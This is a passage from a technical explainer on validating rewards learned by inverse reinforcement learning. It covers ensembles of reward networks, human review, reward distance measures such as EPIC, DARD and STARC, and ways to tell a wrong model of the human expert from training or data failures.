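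In another test, the agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. The data contained little about the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes assigned high rewards there. As a result, some new policies earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one.

The simulated comparisons in these experiments came from exactly the model that the algorithm assumed, so a wrong model of people did not cause the failures. *EvIL* (2024) found a similar remedy for inverse reinforcement learning. Combining several reward models and restarting the policy during training produced rewards that could train new policies, though learning was slow on the simulated robots Walker and Ant. If averaging several networks removes the bad behaviour, false peaks in the reward probably caused it.

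Human judges can catch errors that no fit to the demonstrations would reveal. A policy trained on the naïve gym expert's reward buys a membership and goes home, and few people would approve of that. But judges who share the expert's bias may accept the resulting policy. In the first X–Y–Z layout, a short-sighted judge would be satisfied with a policy that always goes to X.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects that this kind of check takes a lot of computation and doesn't separate a bad reward from a failure to optimise it. Training the same algorithm on a simple hand-written reward in the same environment helps with the second problem. If that training also fails, the learned reward may not be at fault.

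### Tasks with a known reward

The last check uses tasks where we know the reward, for example because we pay the demonstrators for each prize. We learn a reward from their behaviour in the usual way and compare it with the payments. The check works only if the demonstrators care about the payments much more than about effort or boredom.

Two rewards can differ greatly in value and still rank every policy in the same order, so comparing their values directly would be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids this problem. EPIC first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all its shaped variants. If ρ is the correlation between the two standard versions, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is also unaffected by differences in scale.

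EPIC computes the standard version of a reward using averages of that reward over transitions between independently drawn states, many of which could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such transitions because they lie outside its training data. The distance it proposes, DARD, accounts for the environment's dynamics.

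The distance Skalse and Abate used to measure sensitivity to misspecification belongs to a family called STARC. Another distance in the family removes shaping and redistribution by replacing the reward for each action with E[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)], where V(s) is the value of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then scales the results to length 1 as before, but doesn't halve the distance between them, so it can be as large as 2.

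In the first X–Y–Z layout, the replacement turns the true reward into −0.765 for going to X, 0.765 for going to Y, and zero elsewhere. The learned reward that makes Z worthless becomes 0.45 for going to X and −0.45 for going to Y. After scaling, the two rewards are opposites, so the distance between them is 2.

The distance depends on the environment. The learned reward that makes Y unpleasant also has a distance of 2 in the first layout, but 0 in the second, where nobody passes through Y. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used.

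The STARC paper proves that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and that a large distance means the loss is large for some pair of policies. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. In the paper's tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above.

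In continuous tasks, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and sampling noise inflates the estimate. On Reacher, the simulated two-jointed arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have a distance of 0, but its estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true one. Estimates like these can rank rewards, but an estimate of 0.90 alone doesn't show that a reward is wrong. Including a shaped copy of the known reward in the comparison shows how much of the distance is noise.

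### Separating a wrong expert model from other faults

When the true reward is known, we can also simulate a soft-optimal expert for it, generate as many demonstrations as the people gave, and run AIRL on both sets with the same settings. If AIRL recovers the reward from the simulated expert but not from the people, the standard model is probably wrong for those people on those tasks. If it fails on both, the cause is probably the training, the amount of data or the environment.

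When the true reward is unknown, the best evidence is how the errors change with more demonstrations or different training environments. Villin and colleagues' bound on the loss in a new environment has three parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from parts of the reward that the training environments can't reveal, and only different environments reduce it. The third comes from the expert's departure from the true reward, and more demonstrations don't remove it. The bound assumes exact optimisation, so failed training adds more error.

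| Cause of the error | What should reduce it |
|---|---|
| Failed adversarial training | A different training algorithm, or averaging several reward networks |
| Too little data | More demonstrations in the same environments |
| Leftover shaping or other ambiguity | Demonstrations in environments with different dynamics |
| Wrong expert model | A better planner |

Zhang and colleagues' study of reward transfer in AIRL gives an example of the first row. In mazes and on the four-legged Ant, transfer was poor until they changed the algorithm that trained the policy inside AIRL. With only that change, the results were nearly as good as training on the true reward. A wrong expert model therefore could not have been the main cause of the poor transfer.

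The rows can overlap. For the short-sighted expert, demonstrations in the second layout improve the learned reward's predictions even though the planner is still wrong. So the expert model can still be wrong even if the error shrinks when we add environments.

Three of these results are direct evidence against the standard model: a prediction fails even though it is the same under every reward that fits, no single reward fits across several environments, or AIRL recovers a known reward from simulated experts but not from people. A poor fit by a state-only reward is weaker evidence, because the true reward may depend on actions. A strange heatmap or a new policy that behaves badly shows that something is wrong with the reward, but the cause could be any of those listed in the table.

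Rejecting the standard model leaves many alternatives. A short-sighted expert and a far-sighted one who believes the road from Y is closed make the same choices in both X–Y–Z layouts. We could tell them apart by showing the expert that the road is open, which should change only the far-sighted expert's choices. An expert with a different bias might still make the same choices in every layout we tried. The reversed planner and reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would produce the same choices in every possible layout, so ruling that pair out requires a task with a known reward or an assumption about what people want.
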